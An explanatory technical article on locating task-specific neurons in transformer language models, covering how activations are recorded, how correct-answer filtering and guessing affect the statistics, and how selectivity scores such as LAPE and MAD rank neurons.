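# Finding task-specific neurons in language models: recording activations, scoring selectivity and testing causal effect

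## The three-step workflow and the parts of a model it acts on

A task-specific neuron is a small unit inside a language model that one task depends on more than other tasks do. To test whether a model contains such neurons, researchers usually take three steps: they record the activity of the model's neurons while it runs, pick out the neurons whose activity correlates with the task, and then interfere with those neurons to see whether performance on the task drops. Versions of this method date back to 2018 research on machine translation. Researchers have since used it to look for neurons specific to single facts, languages, kinds of image and emotions in speech.

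### Residual stream, MLP block and neuron

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Many papers call the MLP block an FFN, for feed-forward network.

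Each block takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel between layers, since it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the prediction.

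The neurons sit inside the MLP block. In its plain form the block computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \text{act}(hW_1)\,W_2$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position, with $d$ entries. The matrix $W_1$ usually has $4d$ columns, and each column yields one number when multiplied with $h$. The function act then bends that number; the simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. This gives a hidden layer of $4d$ numbers, which $W_2$ converts back into a vector of length $d$. One coordinate of the hidden layer is a neuron, and the number it takes at one token position of one input is its activation.

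Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a gated form of the block:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = (\text{act}(hW_1) \otimes hW_3)\,W_2$$

Here ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first list, $\text{act}(hW_1)$, is the gate. The second, $hW_3$, is the up branch, and $W_2$ is the down-projection. When act is SiLU, a function that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, the block is called SwiGLU. The gated block has three matrices and the plain one has two, so Shazeer reduced the hidden layer from 3,072 to 2,048 neurons to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still predicted missing text slightly better than the ReLU block (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

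Gating gives two places to read a neuron's activation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, read the gate value, before the multiplication. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the input to the down-projection, which is the product of gate and up branch. The two values can have opposite signs. Suppose $hW_1$ gives a neuron the value 2 and $hW_3$ gives it −0.5. The gate value is SiLU(2), about 1.76, and the product is about −0.88. A study that counts a neuron as firing whenever its value exceeds zero would count this one if it read the gate value, but not if it read the product. For some interventions the choice makes no difference, since setting the gate to zero also makes the product zero, and doubling the gate doubles the product. The choice does matter when replacing the activation with an average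 value, because the product can still vary with the up branch when the gate is fixed.

Either way, the neuron affects the rest of the model only through the down-projection. If $a_j$ is the number that neuron $j$ passes to the down-projection and $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W_2$, the block's output is the sum of all the $a_j w_j$. Each neuron therefore adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and a researcher can delete or enlarge that contribution without changing the model's weights. Fang, Bi and colleagues, in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, similarly expand a model's final vector as a sum over all neurons in all layers, plus the attention outputs and the starting vector. They add that the sum captures only direct contributions, although a neuron's output also changes the input of later layers. The sum has a term for every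 neuron, and Tang and colleagues count roughly 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

### Why neurons, and what else one could use

One could also study single coordinates of the residual stream. In theory these have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it and get the same model. In practice some coordinates do stand out, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes to the Adam optimizer used in training. The MLP's hidden layer can't be rotated this way, because act works on each coordinate separately. This is a reason to treat the individual neuron as a natural unit.

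Neurons are an imperfect unit of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can involve many neurons. The main alternative is the features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on a model's activations. An SAE re-expresses those activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. SAEs require extra training and reconstruct the activations imperfectly, which leaves part of the model's computation in an error term that nobody can interpret.

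*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view, held by most researchers for some years, that neurons are too messy for detailed work. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured the wrong thing, the output of the MLP block after the down-projection. When they measured the hidden layer instead, they could account for a behaviour with about a hundred times fewer units, and a better method for estimating each unit's influence closed the gap with SAEs. Their direct comparison is a narrow test, since it rests on subject–verb agreement in template sentences, but it removes the main reason for dismissing neurons outright.

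### The three steps

In an invented example, a model with 352,000 neurons reads a short news item and picks its topic from four options: sport, finance, weather or health. A researcher wants to know whether some neurons matter specifically for recognising weather items.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The model and a set of labelled items that it answers correctly | Run the model unaltered and log every neuron's activation at every token position | Four firing probabilities per neuron, one for each topic |
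| 2. Score and select | The firing probabilities | Score each neuron's selectivity for each topic, rank the neurons and keep the top 0.5% | Four masks of 1,760 neurons |
| 3. Intervene | The model, one mask and a set of new labelled items | Run the model again with the masked neurons at zero, or amplified | The change in accuracy on each of the four topics |

A neuron's firing probability is the share of token positions at which its activation is above zero. Suppose one neuron fires at 62% of positions in weather items and at around 10% in the other three topics, while another fires at about 70% in all four. The second neuron fires more often even on weather items, but only the first is selective, so a sensible rule for the workflow's second step would include only the first in the weather mask.

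Now the researcher zeroes the neurons in the weather mask. If accuracy drops by 14 points on weather items and by one point on the other topics, weather items depend on those neurons and the other topics mostly do not. If accuracy drops by 14 points on all four topics, the neurons matter, but perhaps for reading news or for answering multiple-choice questions in general. Repeating this with each mask gives a four-by-four grid of accuracy changes, and the argument in a study of this kind depends mostly on whether the large changes fall on the diagonal.

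### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

The first two steps can only show that a neuron's activity correlates with a topic. A neuron might fire on weather reports because they contain many numbers and place names, and the model might not use that activity when it chooses an answer. The direction the neuron adds to the residual stream might also not affect the model's choice among the four options.

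Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, showed that a neuron can be strongly active but have little influence on the model's answer. They gave the language model BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and ranked the neurons for each fact both by activation and by an attribution score, which uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer. Each method picked about four neurons per fact. Zeroing the neurons with high attribution cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, while zeroing the strongly active ones cut it by 1.5%. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31% for the high-attribution neurons and lowered it by about 1% for the strongly active ones.

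The neurons in the second ranking were almost as active on random sentences (2.24 on average) as on sentences that expressed the fact (2.47), so the ranking had mostly found neurons that are active all the time. Its failure rules out strong activity as a sign of influence, but doesn't show how well a proper selectivity score would do.

Intervention avoids the problem because the researcher changes only the chosen activations and keeps the input and weights fixed, so any difference in the output comes from that change. Some interventions test whether a set of neurons is necessary for a task, meaning that the model fails at the task without their normal signal. Others test whether the set is sufficient, meaning that the model can still do the task when only those neurons keep their normal signal.

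Arora and colleagues use a pair of measures that makes both ideas exact. Let $m(S)$ be the model's score on the task when the neurons in $S$ run normally and all others stay at their average value, and let

$$F(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that no neuron runs normally. If $F(S)$ is close to 1, the set is sufficient. If $F$ is close to 0 for all the neurons outside $S$, the model cannot manage without $S$, and the set is necessary. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both counts for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. (The figure counts one neuron at two token positions as two.)

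The third step of the workflow usually applies a weaker standard than this. Zeroing a mask tests necessity only as a matter of degree. A loss of 14 points means that the task depends on those neurons, but the model may still get most items right. Amplifying a mask tests whether its neurons can push the output towards a category while the rest of the model runs normally, which is much weaker than sufficiency as defined above.

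A neuron may be necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, both or neither. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a toy circuit. If the output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring A alone does not repair a broken run. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs a broken run, but removing one has no effect because the other still produces the output. In that second case, a researcher who removed only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so an ablation that has no effect is poor evidence that a neuron is idle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term "strong evidence" for cases where removing the component destroys the behaviour, copying in its value from an intact run restores it, and the effect holds on fresh examples.

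### Where the workflow comes from

The early studies used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, and used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the network's hidden state. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 models on English text, most of them to translate it. They reasoned that a neuron is probably important if its activity has a close match in independently trained models. In an English–Spanish model with 500 neurons, erasing the 50 top-ranked ones lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with two or three points for the bottom 50. They could also change specific features of a translation by resetting neurons. Resetting a single neuron turned a past-tense verb into the present in 67% of attempts, while attempts to change gender succeeded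 only 21% of the time, even with five neurons.

Several of the same researchers also used a supervised method. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations, ranked neurons by the size of the classifier's weights, and checked the ranking by zeroing neurons. Narrow categories such as determiners depended on few neurons, while verbs and place names depended on many. This suggests that the answer to the opening question may differ by category.

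Dai and colleagues then searched the transformer's MLP block, where most later work has also looked. Tang and colleagues looked for neurons specific to languages rather than facts. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, computed how often each neuron fired in each language, and used an entropy score, LAPE, to select the 1% of neurons whose firing was most concentrated in particular languages. Zeroing the Chinese neurons of the largest LLaMA-2 model lowered GPT-4's grade for its Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale. The Vietnamese grade barely changed (3.70 to 3.64), but the Japanese grade fell from 2.86 to 2.31. About a quarter of the neurons selected for Chinese and Japanese were the same, which the researchers attributed to shared characters.

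Three studies from 2024 looked for such neurons in models that handle more than text. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied Tang's method to five kinds of image, including medical scans and satellite pictures, and found that manipulating the selected neurons changed accuracy by 10% at most. *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) looked for neurons specific to text, images or sound. It argued against using firing probability as the only measure, because a neuron that fires rarely but strongly may contribute more than one that is often weakly active. Deactivating 2% of neurons lowered the score of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL from 0.56 to 0.24. Fang and colleagues scored neurons by activation times output weight, and found that the neurons responsible for the word "dog" typically differ from those responsible for a generated picture of a dog.

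In January 2026, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman named the workflow "log-identify-intervene" in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, crediting it to the Tang, Huo, Huang and Fang studies. They log gate values on items that the model answers correctly, compare several selection rules, and then zero or amplify the chosen neurons. With the better rules, zeroing the neurons for one emotion mainly hurt recognition of that emotion. By October, others had applied the workflow to detecting signs of cognitive impairment in speech. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) also logs gate values and keeps the top 0.5% of neurons, but it uses a recording in the logging step only if the model classifies it correctly under both orders of the answer options.

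## Recording activations on correctly answered items

All later steps of the workflow use the firing probabilities from the recording step. Small decisions during recording, such as which tokens to count or which items to leave out, can therefore change which neurons a study labels task-specific.

### Running the model and marking its answers

The researcher first runs the unmodified model on every item set aside for finding neurons and marks each answer right or wrong. Most of the recent studies use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. In the emotion study by Zhao and colleagues, the model hears a clip and replies with the number of an emotion. Their marking program takes the last valid number in the reply, since a model may mention other options before its final answer. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* reads the scores that the model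 assigns to the two option letters at the first step of its answer, so it doesn't need to parse text.

Some errors at this stage are easy to miss. Several of the models in that study sample their answers at random by default, so the researchers switched them all to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. They also found that the software shipped with one model, Qwen3-Omni, cut off every recording after 30 seconds without warning. The median recording in their main corpus lasts 47 seconds, so without a correction the model would have received only the first 30 seconds of more than half the recordings.

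### Hooks and where to attach them

Researchers read activations while the model runs by attaching forward hooks, small functions that the deep-learning software calls each time a chosen part of the network finishes its computation. A hook receives that part's output and can copy it or count something in it without changing the rest of the computation. One hook per layer is enough, because the MLP block computes all of a layer's neurons at once.

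A hook on the SiLU function records the gate output, and a hook on the input to the down-projection records the product of the gate output and the up branch. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) uses the absolute value of this product.

The absolute value is useful because the sign of a neuron's product is arbitrary. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the symmetry behind this. Flipping the sign of all the weights that produce a neuron's up value, and of the neuron's row in the down-projection, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but reverses the sign of the product at every token. A product that was positive at 30% of positions becomes positive at 70% of them. A firing probability based on the product's sign therefore depends partly on which of the two equivalent sets of weights training happened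 to produce. The gate's sign is not arbitrary in this way, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

The gate value also has a drawback, since it doesn't account for the up branch. A neuron with a large gate value and an up value near zero counts as firing even though it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

### What "above zero" means

SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, which is always positive, so the output always has the same sign as the input (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025, *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*). A gate activation therefore exceeds zero exactly when the gate's input does.

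With ReLU, a neuron that fails this test outputs zero. With SiLU, it still outputs a small negative number, which can be as low as about −0.28. An input of 0.1 gives an output of 0.05 and counts as firing. An input of −1 gives −0.27 and doesn't count, although it contributes about five times as much if the up value is the same. Gerstner and Schütze report cases where these weakly negative values matter, and Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object to the zero threshold for the same reason. They instead set the threshold at the 90th percentile of activations, which picks out largely different neurons from LAPE.

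Reducing each activation to a yes or no also discards its strength, which was the objection raised in *MINER*. Suppose a neuron's gate is positive at 30% of positions in both sport and weather items, but averages 0.2 when positive in sport and 4 when positive in weather. Its firing probability is the same for both topics, so a selector that uses only firing probabilities will rate it as unselective. However, the count is robust to outliers, because a single enormous activation adds only one to it but could dominate an average.

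### Which token positions to count

The prompt for one item usually contains instructions, the text or recording, and the answer options. The model computes an activation for every neuron at every token of the prompt. Most studies use all tokens except special markers and padding (filler that makes the sequences in a batch equally long). The culture study by Zhao and colleagues keeps the tokens that represent the image as well as the words of the question. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) excludes the instructions as well as the padding and special markers.

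Instructions that come before the content are the same in every item, and the model processes them before it has seen the content. They add the same activity to every item, which shrinks the differences between categories. They can also create false differences when item length differs between categories. For example, a neuron that fires at 40 instruction tokens and nowhere else has a firing probability of 40/200, or 20%, in a category whose items have 160 further tokens, and 40/400, or 10%, in a category whose items have 360. The neuron looks twice as active in the first category, although it doesn't respond to the content of either.

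The model can use tokens that come after the content to process the preceding text or audio. In *Concentrated Causal Influence*, zeroing the selected neurons at the question and answer options shifted the model's decisions more than zeroing them on the recording or the transcript. Counting only content tokens would leave out the positions where those neurons had the most influence.

The same study shows that the choice of token positions can greatly change which neurons are selected. The researchers gave two models a recording together with its transcript, and selected neurons for the "cognitively healthy" answer once from the audio tokens and once from the transcript tokens. Of all the neurons in either set, only 9% were in both for Kimi-Audio and 16% for Qwen3-Omni. These overlaps are well above chance (under 1%), but small given that both sets came from the same model and the same items.

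Some researchers record only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. This avoids dealing with varying length, but it yields only one observation per item. With 15 items per category, a firing probability can take only 16 different values, so many neurons will tie. Activations at this position may also have more to do with producing a particular option letter than with the topic.

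A third option is to record while the model writes its answer. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) does this for the first five output tokens, across 200 sampled answers to the same question. Recording generated tokens suits open-ended tasks, where the computation of interest may happen during writing. However, the model produces different text for each item, so a neuron that responds to the word "rain" in the model's own answer can look like a neuron for recognising weather reports.

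### Counting instead of storing

Once the researcher has settled on a site and a set of positions, the statistics are simple. For category $c$ and neuron $n$ in layer $l$,

$$K^{(c)}_{l,n} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[a^{(i)}_{l,n,t} > 0\right], \qquad T^{(c)} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}, \qquad P^{(c)}_{l,n} = \frac{K^{(c)}_{l,n}}{T^{(c)}}$$

The sums run over the items $i$ kept for the category and their token positions $t$. The activation is $a$, and $m$ is 1 for a valid position and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. So $K$ counts how often the neuron fired, $T$ counts the valid positions, and $P$ is the firing probability.

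A program can do all of this in one pass over the data:

```
set K[c, l, n] and T[c] to 0 for all categories, layers and neurons

for each item, with category c:
    put the answer options in random order
    run the model on the prompt; in each layer l, the hook computes
        k[l, n] = number of valid positions where gate[n] > 0
    t = number of valid positions
    if the model's answer is correct and category c is not yet full:
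        K[c] += k
        T[c] += t

P[c, l, n] = K[c, l, n] / T[c]
```

The hook counts activations before the answer is checked, so the program holds the current item's counts in memory and adds them to the totals only if the answer is correct.

Running totals save a lot of memory. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, or 530,432 in total. One of the two categories in *Concentrated Causal Influence* contributed 61,434 tokens, from 15 recordings with two option orders each. The storage for that category would be roughly as follows.

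| What the program keeps | Size | What the researcher can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation, at 16 bits | 65 GB | Anything |
| One bit per activation (above zero or not) | 4.1 GB | The token positions and the items |
| One count per neuron for each of the 30 runs | 64 MB | The items |
| One running count per neuron | 2.1 MB | Nothing |

Storing raw activations is impractical at the scale of the language study by Tang and colleagues. With 352,000 neurons and 100 million tokens, they would take up about 70 terabytes per language, compared with 1.4 megabytes for the counts. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* instead stores each neuron's average strength per prompt, citing limited hardware. For studies with a few hundred items, separate counts for each run are probably the best compromise. They let the researcher try a stricter filter, or check how much the result depends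 on a few items, without running the model again.

Pooling tokens gives long items more weight. Recordings in the main corpus of *Concentrated Causal Influence* last between 11 and 220 seconds, so the longest contributes about 20 times as many audio tokens as the shortest. A researcher who has separate counts for each item can instead compute a firing probability per item and average the probabilities.

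Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Researchers must therefore also decide what to record for neurons in the experts a token doesn't reach. *Concentrated Causal Influence* treats every unit of every expert as a neuron and sets its activation to zero at tokens that don't reach its expert. In Qwen3-Omni each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, so the average firing probability cannot exceed 6.25%. If a neuron has a high firing probability in one category, its gate may be open more often, or more tokens may reach its expert.

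### Balancing categories and shuffling options

The precision of an estimated firing probability depends on the number of tokens used to compute it. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues give its sampling variance as roughly $P(1-P)/T$, and $T$ varied more than tenfold across their combinations of language and emotion. For a true firing probability of 30%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points with 20,000 tokens and 1.0 with 2,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because neighbouring tokens in one recording are not independent observations. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, more will look unusual by chance in categories with fewer tokens, and a method that selects extreme values will include them.

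Researchers therefore usually cap the number of items per category. In the emotion study, Qwen2.5-Omni correctly recognised 210 happy clips and at least 500 frustrated clips among those available for finding neurons in one dataset. Zhao and colleagues used at most 200 clips per emotion. The cap discards data, but a few dozen items may be enough, since gains in the multilingual study levelled off after about 50.

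Equal numbers of items don't guarantee equal numbers of tokens. With 15 recordings per category, Qwen2.5-Omni still had 42,988 tokens for healthy speakers and 61,434 for impaired ones. Huo and colleagues matched the token totals instead, at around 20 million for each kind of image in one of their models. Neither method removes other differences between the categories. In the cognitive-impairment data, seven recordings, all from people with dementia or mild impairment, had a lower sampling rate than the rest. The researchers excluded them because a neuron that responds to muffled sound could otherwise have been mistaken for one that responds to impairment.

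The order of the answer options can cause a similar confusion. If "weather" is always option C, a neuron that fires when the model is about to answer C will look like a weather neuron. The emotion study randomizes the option numbers for each item, so a preference for one number can't favour any one emotion. *Concentrated Causal Influence* runs every item in both possible orders and averages the model's scores, which exactly cancels any constant preference for one letter.

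### Why keep only correct answers

The filter on correct answers is newer than the workflow. Tang and colleagues recorded activations on Wikipedia text, which has no questions to answer. Huo and colleagues used questions with known answers but recorded activations on whole sets of image–question pairs, without filtering for correct answers. The filter appears in the culture study of October 2025 and in the emotion and cognitive-impairment studies that followed. The emotion study credits the earlier papers with a workflow that includes the filter, which could give the impression that all of them used it.

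The argument for keeping only correctly answered items is that a model that misjudges an item may not be doing the task at all. If it mistakes a weather report for a finance story, including the activations from that run could make it harder to see how the model recognizes weather reports. Zhao and colleagues call their motivation pragmatic, since correct items should give cleaner statistics.

Two studies support the premise that correct and incorrect runs differ internally. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. Prompts that models answered correctly activated more of the heads associated with the task, and activated them more strongly. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) counted the neurons that became active while models wrote their answers. Correct answers activated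 far fewer neurons than incorrect ones, during which the models repeatedly switched strategy. The two results are compatible, since a model might use the relevant parts more and everything else less. Neither study tested whether using only correctly answered items leads to a better choice of neurons.

The filter also has drawbacks, the most obvious being a bias towards easy items. A model may recognise a weather report that contains the word "forecast" but miss one about flood damage to crops. The neurons found on the surviving items may then respond to "forecast" and do little for weather reports in general. The cognitive-impairment data contain a hint of this problem. Across all 297 recordings available for finding neurons, impaired speakers spoke 0.47 standard deviations more slowly than healthy ones. In the filtered groups of 15, the difference was as large as 1.38 standard deviations.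 Groups that small also differ by chance, so the filter may not explain the whole increase.

The filter also makes it impossible to separate an item's content from the model's answer. The model labeled every remaining weather report "weather", so a neuron that represents the topic of the text and a neuron that prepares the answer "weather" will have the same activation profile.

Finally, the filter lets in lucky guesses.

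### How many correct answers are guesses

Suppose a question has $m$ options, and the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{ma - 1}{m - 1}$$

With four options and an accuracy of 50%, the share of items the model knows, $k$, is (4 × 0.5 − 1)/3, or one third. The model guesses on the other two thirds and gets a quarter of those right, which is one sixth of all items. Since it answers half of all items correctly, one third of its correct answers are guesses.

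| Accuracy (four options) | Items the model knows | Guesses among correct answers | Guesses among items correct in three independent shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13% | 62% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 3% |
| 70% | 60% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 87% | 4% | 0.2% |

The models in the emotion study chose among five emotions and were right between 45% and 65% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. By the same formula, between 14% and 31% of their correct answers would be guesses.

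Guesses weaken the statistics, but the filter is still useful. Suppose the weather neuron from the earlier example fires at 62% of positions when the model recognises a weather report and at 10% when it doesn't. With an accuracy of 50% and no filter, its firing probability on weather items would be about 27%. The filter would raise this to 45%, a large improvement but still well short of 62%.

Real models rarely guess evenly, which can make the problem worse. Suppose every guess is "sport". With equal numbers of items per topic, overall accuracy is still 50%, but the model gets every sport item right and only a third of the others. Two thirds of its correct sport answers are guesses, while none of its correct weather answers are. *Concentrated Causal Influence* reports an extreme case in which one model, MOSS-Audio-8B, labelled every speaker in the main evaluation set as impaired. It was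 therefore "correct" about all 67 impaired speakers without distinguishing them from the others. The researchers excluded this model for poor overall performance, but a filter on correct answers alone would have kept all of the impaired speakers' recordings.

The formula also assumes that the model either identifies the correct answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that could always rule out two wrong options out of four would reach 50% accuracy by guessing between the other two. Its activations on those items might still be informative, because ruling out two options takes some knowledge of the topic.

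### Checking the filter

The simplest safeguard is to ask each question several times with the options in a different order. A random guess among four options is right three times in a row only once in 64 attempts, which is why the last column of the table is much lower. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* that lucky answers mislead the search for neurons, and they create three reshuffled versions of every question. They keep every item and add up each neuron's score over the three versions, so a neuron that helps only by chance should get a lower total.

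Reshuffling the answer options works well against a preference for a position or a letter, but it has no effect on a preference for a particular answer, since a model that outputs "sport" when uncertain will do so in any order. A researcher can detect this kind of preference by comparing accuracy across categories, or by asking the question with the text removed and checking which answer the model gives.

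Stricter filters also leave fewer items. *Concentrated Causal Influence* requires the model to answer correctly in both orders and to give the correct option a probability at least 0.1 higher than the other option each time. Given both speech and transcript, Qwen2.5-Omni met this standard on 24 of 152 recordings of healthy speakers and 16 of 145 recordings of impaired speakers. Fewer of these 40 recordings are probably guesses, but they are also the easiest ones for the model, so the stricter filter may increase the bias toward easy items.

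Rewording the question tests whether a correct answer depends on the exact phrasing. Kimi-Audio, for instance, became unreliable on one type of input when the same researchers paraphrased the prompt. Items the model gets right under several wordings are safer to record.

Comparing these with wrongly answered items is the most informative check, because the content and the model's answer differ in those items. In the news example, the researcher would compare a neuron's firing probability in weather reports that the model labelled "weather", weather reports that it labelled "finance", and finance stories that it labelled "weather". A neuron that responds to the text should be active in both groups of weather reports, while one that tracks the model's answer should be active in both groups labelled "weather".

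*Concentrated Causal Influence* makes this comparison. Neurons selected from unfiltered recordings, using only the diagnosis, partly matched those selected with the filter. Neurons selected from wrong or low-confidence recordings matched the filtered selection less well, and barely overlapped with the neurons for the opposite diagnosis. If the selected neurons merely followed the model's answer, the selector should have picked the "impaired" neurons for healthy speakers whom the model misclassified. The researchers conclude that the diagnosis accounts for more of the selection than the filter does. However, overlap between the selected sets doesn't establish which set has the larger effect on the model's answers.

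## Scoring neurons by when they fire

A selector uses the recorded firing probabilities to rank neurons, and the top-ranked neurons form the mask. Selectors can choose very different neurons from the same probabilities because each defines selectivity differently.

### Firing probability and entropy

The simplest selector ranks neurons by the firing probability itself. If $P_c$ is a neuron's firing probability in category $c$, its score is

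$$\text{LAP}(c) = P_c$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy, though researchers also use it for categories other than languages. The table below applies LAPE and three other scores to three invented neurons from the news example. A low LAPE indicates a selective neuron, whereas the other three scores rank the best candidates highest.

| Neuron | Weather | Sport | Finance | Health | LAP (weather) | LAPE | MAD (weather) | ConAct (weather) |
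|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.09 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

LAP ranks C first, although C also fires at 70% of positions in every other topic. The culture study by Zhao and colleagues shows the effect of zeroing such neurons. For each of 25 cultures, they used LAP to choose a mask of 1% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL. Zeroing the neurons in a mask changed about 17% of the model's answers to questions about that culture and about 17% of its answers about the other cultures.

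LAPE measures how unevenly a neuron's firing is spread over the categories. It first divides each firing probability by the neuron's total, so that the results sum to 1, and then takes the entropy:

$$\tilde{P}_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_c \tilde{P}_c \ln \tilde{P}_c$$

The entropy is zero for a neuron that fires in only one category and highest for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them. With four categories, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). C comes close to this maximum, so LAPE correctly treats it as unselective.

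A and B both score 1.09 nats. B's firing probabilities are a tenth of A's, and dividing by the total removes that difference. But B fires at only 6% of positions even in weather items, so zeroing it would usually change very little.

Neurons that seldom fire can also get a low entropy by chance. Suppose the four topics have equal numbers of tokens, and a neuron with no preference among them fires only three times in the whole recording. If the firings are independent, there is a one in 16 chance that they all fall in the same topic, which gives the neuron a perfect score of zero. In a model with 352,000 neurons, those that score well by chance could make up much of a mask.

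LAPE therefore needs a threshold. Tang and colleagues pool the firing probabilities of all neurons in all languages and take the 95th percentile, which was 0.515 for the largest LLaMA-2 model. A neuron qualifies only if its firing probability exceeds this threshold in at least one language. With the same threshold in the news example, A would qualify and B would not.

The threshold also excludes some selective neurons. B might respond to words such as "rain" and "forecast", which make up only a small part of a weather report. MAD and ConAct also rank B last, because they use absolute differences in firing probability. All of these scores favour neurons that fire throughout a text. This works well for languages, because nearly every token of a French text is French, but less well for topics.

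### Assigning neurons to categories

LAPE gives each neuron a single score that isn't tied to any category. A neuron that fires at 60% of positions in weather items and 20% in sport items would have the same entropy if those two rates were swapped. To build a weather mask, the researcher needs another rule to assign the selective neurons to categories.

Tang and colleagues assign a neuron to every language in which its firing probability exceeds the threshold, so one neuron can belong to several masks. A neuron that fires at 60% of positions in weather, 58% in sport and 5% in each of the other two topics has an entropy of 0.97, lower than A's, and would go into both the weather and sport masks. This follows from their description of language-specific neurons as ones that fire mainly for "one or two languages".

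In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues used a different rule. After applying the threshold, they kept a pool of the lowest-entropy neurons, at most 5% of all neurons. For each culture's mask, they then chose the neurons in this pool that fired most often for that culture, up to 1% of all neurons. With 25 masks of 1% drawn from a 5% pool, the average neuron in the pool must have belonged to at least five masks. This final choice also used firing probability alone, as LAP does.

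In LLaVA-v1.6, zeroing the neurons in the LAPE masks lowered accuracy by 4.43 percentage points on a mask's own culture and by 4.44 on the others. LAPE did badly in this comparison, but this may be due as much to the assignment rule as to the entropy score.

### Deviation from the mean and margin over the runner-up

MAD, the mean activation difference, has a category built in. It compares the firing probability in one category with the neuron's average over all of them:

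$$\text{MAD}(c) = \left|P_c - \bar{P}\right|, \qquad \bar{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c'} P_{c'}$$

where $k$ is the number of categories. A's average is 0.25, so its score for weather is 0.35. B scores 0.035 and C 0.19, which gives the order A, C, B. The average includes the category itself, but this only rescales the score. MAD equals $(k-1)/k$ times the gap between $P_c$ and the average of the other categories, so it produces the same ranking as that gap would.

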